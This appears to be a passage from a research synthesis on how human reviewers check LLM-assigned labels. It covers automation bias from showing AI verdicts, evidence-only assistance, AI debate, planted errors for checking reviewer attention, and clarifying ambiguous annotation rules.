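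The DeepMind experiment had gold labels, so the AI's effect on raters could be measured separately for cases where it was right and cases where it was wrong. On doubtful sentences where the AI was right, showing raters its evidence, reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy from 71% to 86%. Where the AI was wrong, the same display made them significantly less accurate than the 61.5% they achieved alone, which largely cancelled out the gain.

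Not every study finds that explanations sway people. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), participants predicted people's incomes and whether offenders would reoffend, with help from an AI model's predictions. Adding an LLM's written analysis did not significantly change their accuracy or how much they relied on the model.

Reviewers can also reject AI advice too often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode an AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of the advice they overrode was correct. Presenting the advice differently changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

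Reviewers often miss errors that they can recognise only by applying a written definition. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly read from company reports. The researchers had planted errors in the figures. Participants caught 82% of the spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required applying the definitions. Most of a good classifier's mistakes are probably of this last kind. For example, the label *diagnosed* looks correct on "I've been told I may have social anxiety" unless the reviewer has the definition in mind.

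Beck and colleagues also found that people rejected fewer figures when they had to type in the right value after each rejection. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, so accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. People who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it, mainly because they missed fewer errors. A project with 250 intents could reduce the drop in rejections by asking reviewers only whether each label is right, and collecting replacement labels later.

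### What should the reviewer see?

The DeepMind team compared nine kinds of assistance, and only one improved accuracy on the doubtful sentences. Showing the AI's search results and selected quotes, without its reasoning or verdict, raised accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. This assistance helped when the AI was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and did no harm when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%).

*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) argues for a similar division of work. Showing experts the AI's decision anchors them, but hiding all of its output leaves them without help on a hard task, so experts decide which information matters and the AI only finds it. For the anxiety project, the software could highlight "I've been told" and show the diagnosis rule beside the post, without showing either model's label.

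This help may stop working as reviewers improve. In a later round, the same pool of raters, with more practice, reached 82.7% on the full set without help, up from 75.1%. The quotes no longer made a measurable difference, and showing the AI's full analysis with its verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. Jain and colleagues at DeepMind conclude that the form of assistance has to change with the raters' skill.

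Showing reviewers arguments for both answers has had mixed results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 with help from GPT-4o. When two AI advisers argued for opposite answers over three rounds, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, who argued for the right answer about half the time, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. At DeepMind, showing raters two opposing analyses neither helped nor hurt. Unlike the DeepMind raters, participants in the COVID study could question the advisers. Their sessions took about 11 minutes each, so reviewing 400 flags this way would take about 73 hours. Debate is therefore practical only for a few important cases.

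Participants in the COVID study also recorded an answer before hearing any advice, but this did little to protect them from wrong advice. When they were right and the single adviser argued for the wrong answer, 51% switched to it, compared with 75% who switched when they were wrong and the adviser was right. Hiding the verdict until the reviewer has answered is therefore useful mainly if the project keeps the first answer.

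*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what sentences reveal about their speakers, shows annotators the LLM's output only after their first judgement. An expert then relabels the disagreements under refined guidelines. The comparison mainly revealed labels that the annotators had missed. For most labels, their precision was above 0.9 but their recall was often around 0.5. For example, they did not mark an Italian remark that something "doesn't look vegetarian" as a clue that the speaker is vegetarian.

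A verifier project could use the same order. The reviewer first labels the post using only the rules, and software compares that label with the classifier's. The reviewer then sees the LLM's reason, in case it points to something they missed. If they want to change their label, a second person who hasn't seen the reason decides.

Hiding the LLM's verdict doesn't work if reviewers know that every post in their queue was flagged. Mixing in posts whose labels the LLM accepted solves this, which is another reason to review a random share of them. Planting known errors in the queue would help show whether reviewers are still paying attention. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that tired reviewers drift into passive agreement and suggests rewarding them for finding the LLM's errors. The bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment had no effect, so rewarding reviewers may matter less than measuring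 their attention.

### When competent people disagree

Reviewers can also disagree because the rule is unclear. For example, the anxiety project's rule doesn't settle whether "I've been told I may have social anxiety" reports a diagnosis. If the verifier flags the label *diagnosed* on that post, two careful reviewers could disagree about the flag. A third could break the tie, but the rule would still be unclear for the next such post.

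Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, describe a way to find such rules. They run an LLM on texts that already have labels and look for pairs of categories that it often confuses. A researcher then reads five to ten examples of each confusion and sorts them by cause:

- The rule clearly supports the existing label, so the LLM made a mistake.
- The rule clearly supports the LLM's label, or similar texts have different labels, so the existing labels need another look.
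- The rule is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, and the researcher can clarify it without changing what the project measures.
- Settling the case would take a new criterion, which is a decision for the people who defined the category.

Tai and Li rewrite a rule only if the same defect explains most of the examples. One of their two rulebooks sorts news reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 types. Its entry for assassination required deliberate targeting, but a clarification also counted any body found with bullet wounds or signs of torture. They added that the report must indicate that someone singled out the victim. They also rewrote the vague entry for "other". On new texts, the LLM's F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.54 for "other" and from 0.73 to 0.77 for riots, whose rule they hadn't changed. The average over all 12 types barely changed.

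With the same rulebook, the LLM often missed government attacks on civilians, but Tai and Li did not change the rule for these attacks. Near-identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses had different labels, so the problem was in the labels.

The other rulebook, which covers politicians' statements about European summits, shows how much written rules can leave out. After several rounds of training, its original coders reached an agreement of 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Independent coders who, like a verifier, had only the published rules reached about 0.43.

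Revising a rule to make it clearer for one LLM may not help another. Tai and Li wrote one revision to fix Gemma's mistakes on the summit statements, and it lowered Llama's average F1 by 0.035. A higher F1 shows only that the model reproduces the existing labels better, so the experts still have to decide whether the new rule captures what the project wants to measure.

If the anxiety project decides that "I've been told" doesn't count unless the author mentions a clinician, it also has to relabel the affected training posts. Otherwise, the classifier will keep labeling such posts the old way, and the verifier will keep flagging those labels.

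Reviewers should discuss a disagreement before deciding to keep both labels, because many disagreements are oversights. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, the two experts agreed on 76% of the items before discussion and 93% after it. In most of the changes, one expert had found an inconsistency that the other had missed.

Some texts still have two defensible labels after that. Brunello and colleagues judged that 18% of the sentences in one dataset and 51% in the other were ambiguous, and they counted ambiguity separately from error. Scoring a model against a single label penalises it for choosing another valid one. A labelling project can instead record how many reviewers chose each label and count either as correct when measuring accuracy.

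On subjects such as hate speech, the differences in people's opinions may themselves be worth recording. In that case, people should label the texts before they see the LLM's verdict. When Schroeder and colleagues highlighted GPT-4's suggestions in the interface, the share of its labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to 38%, so most of the apparent consensus came from the suggestions.
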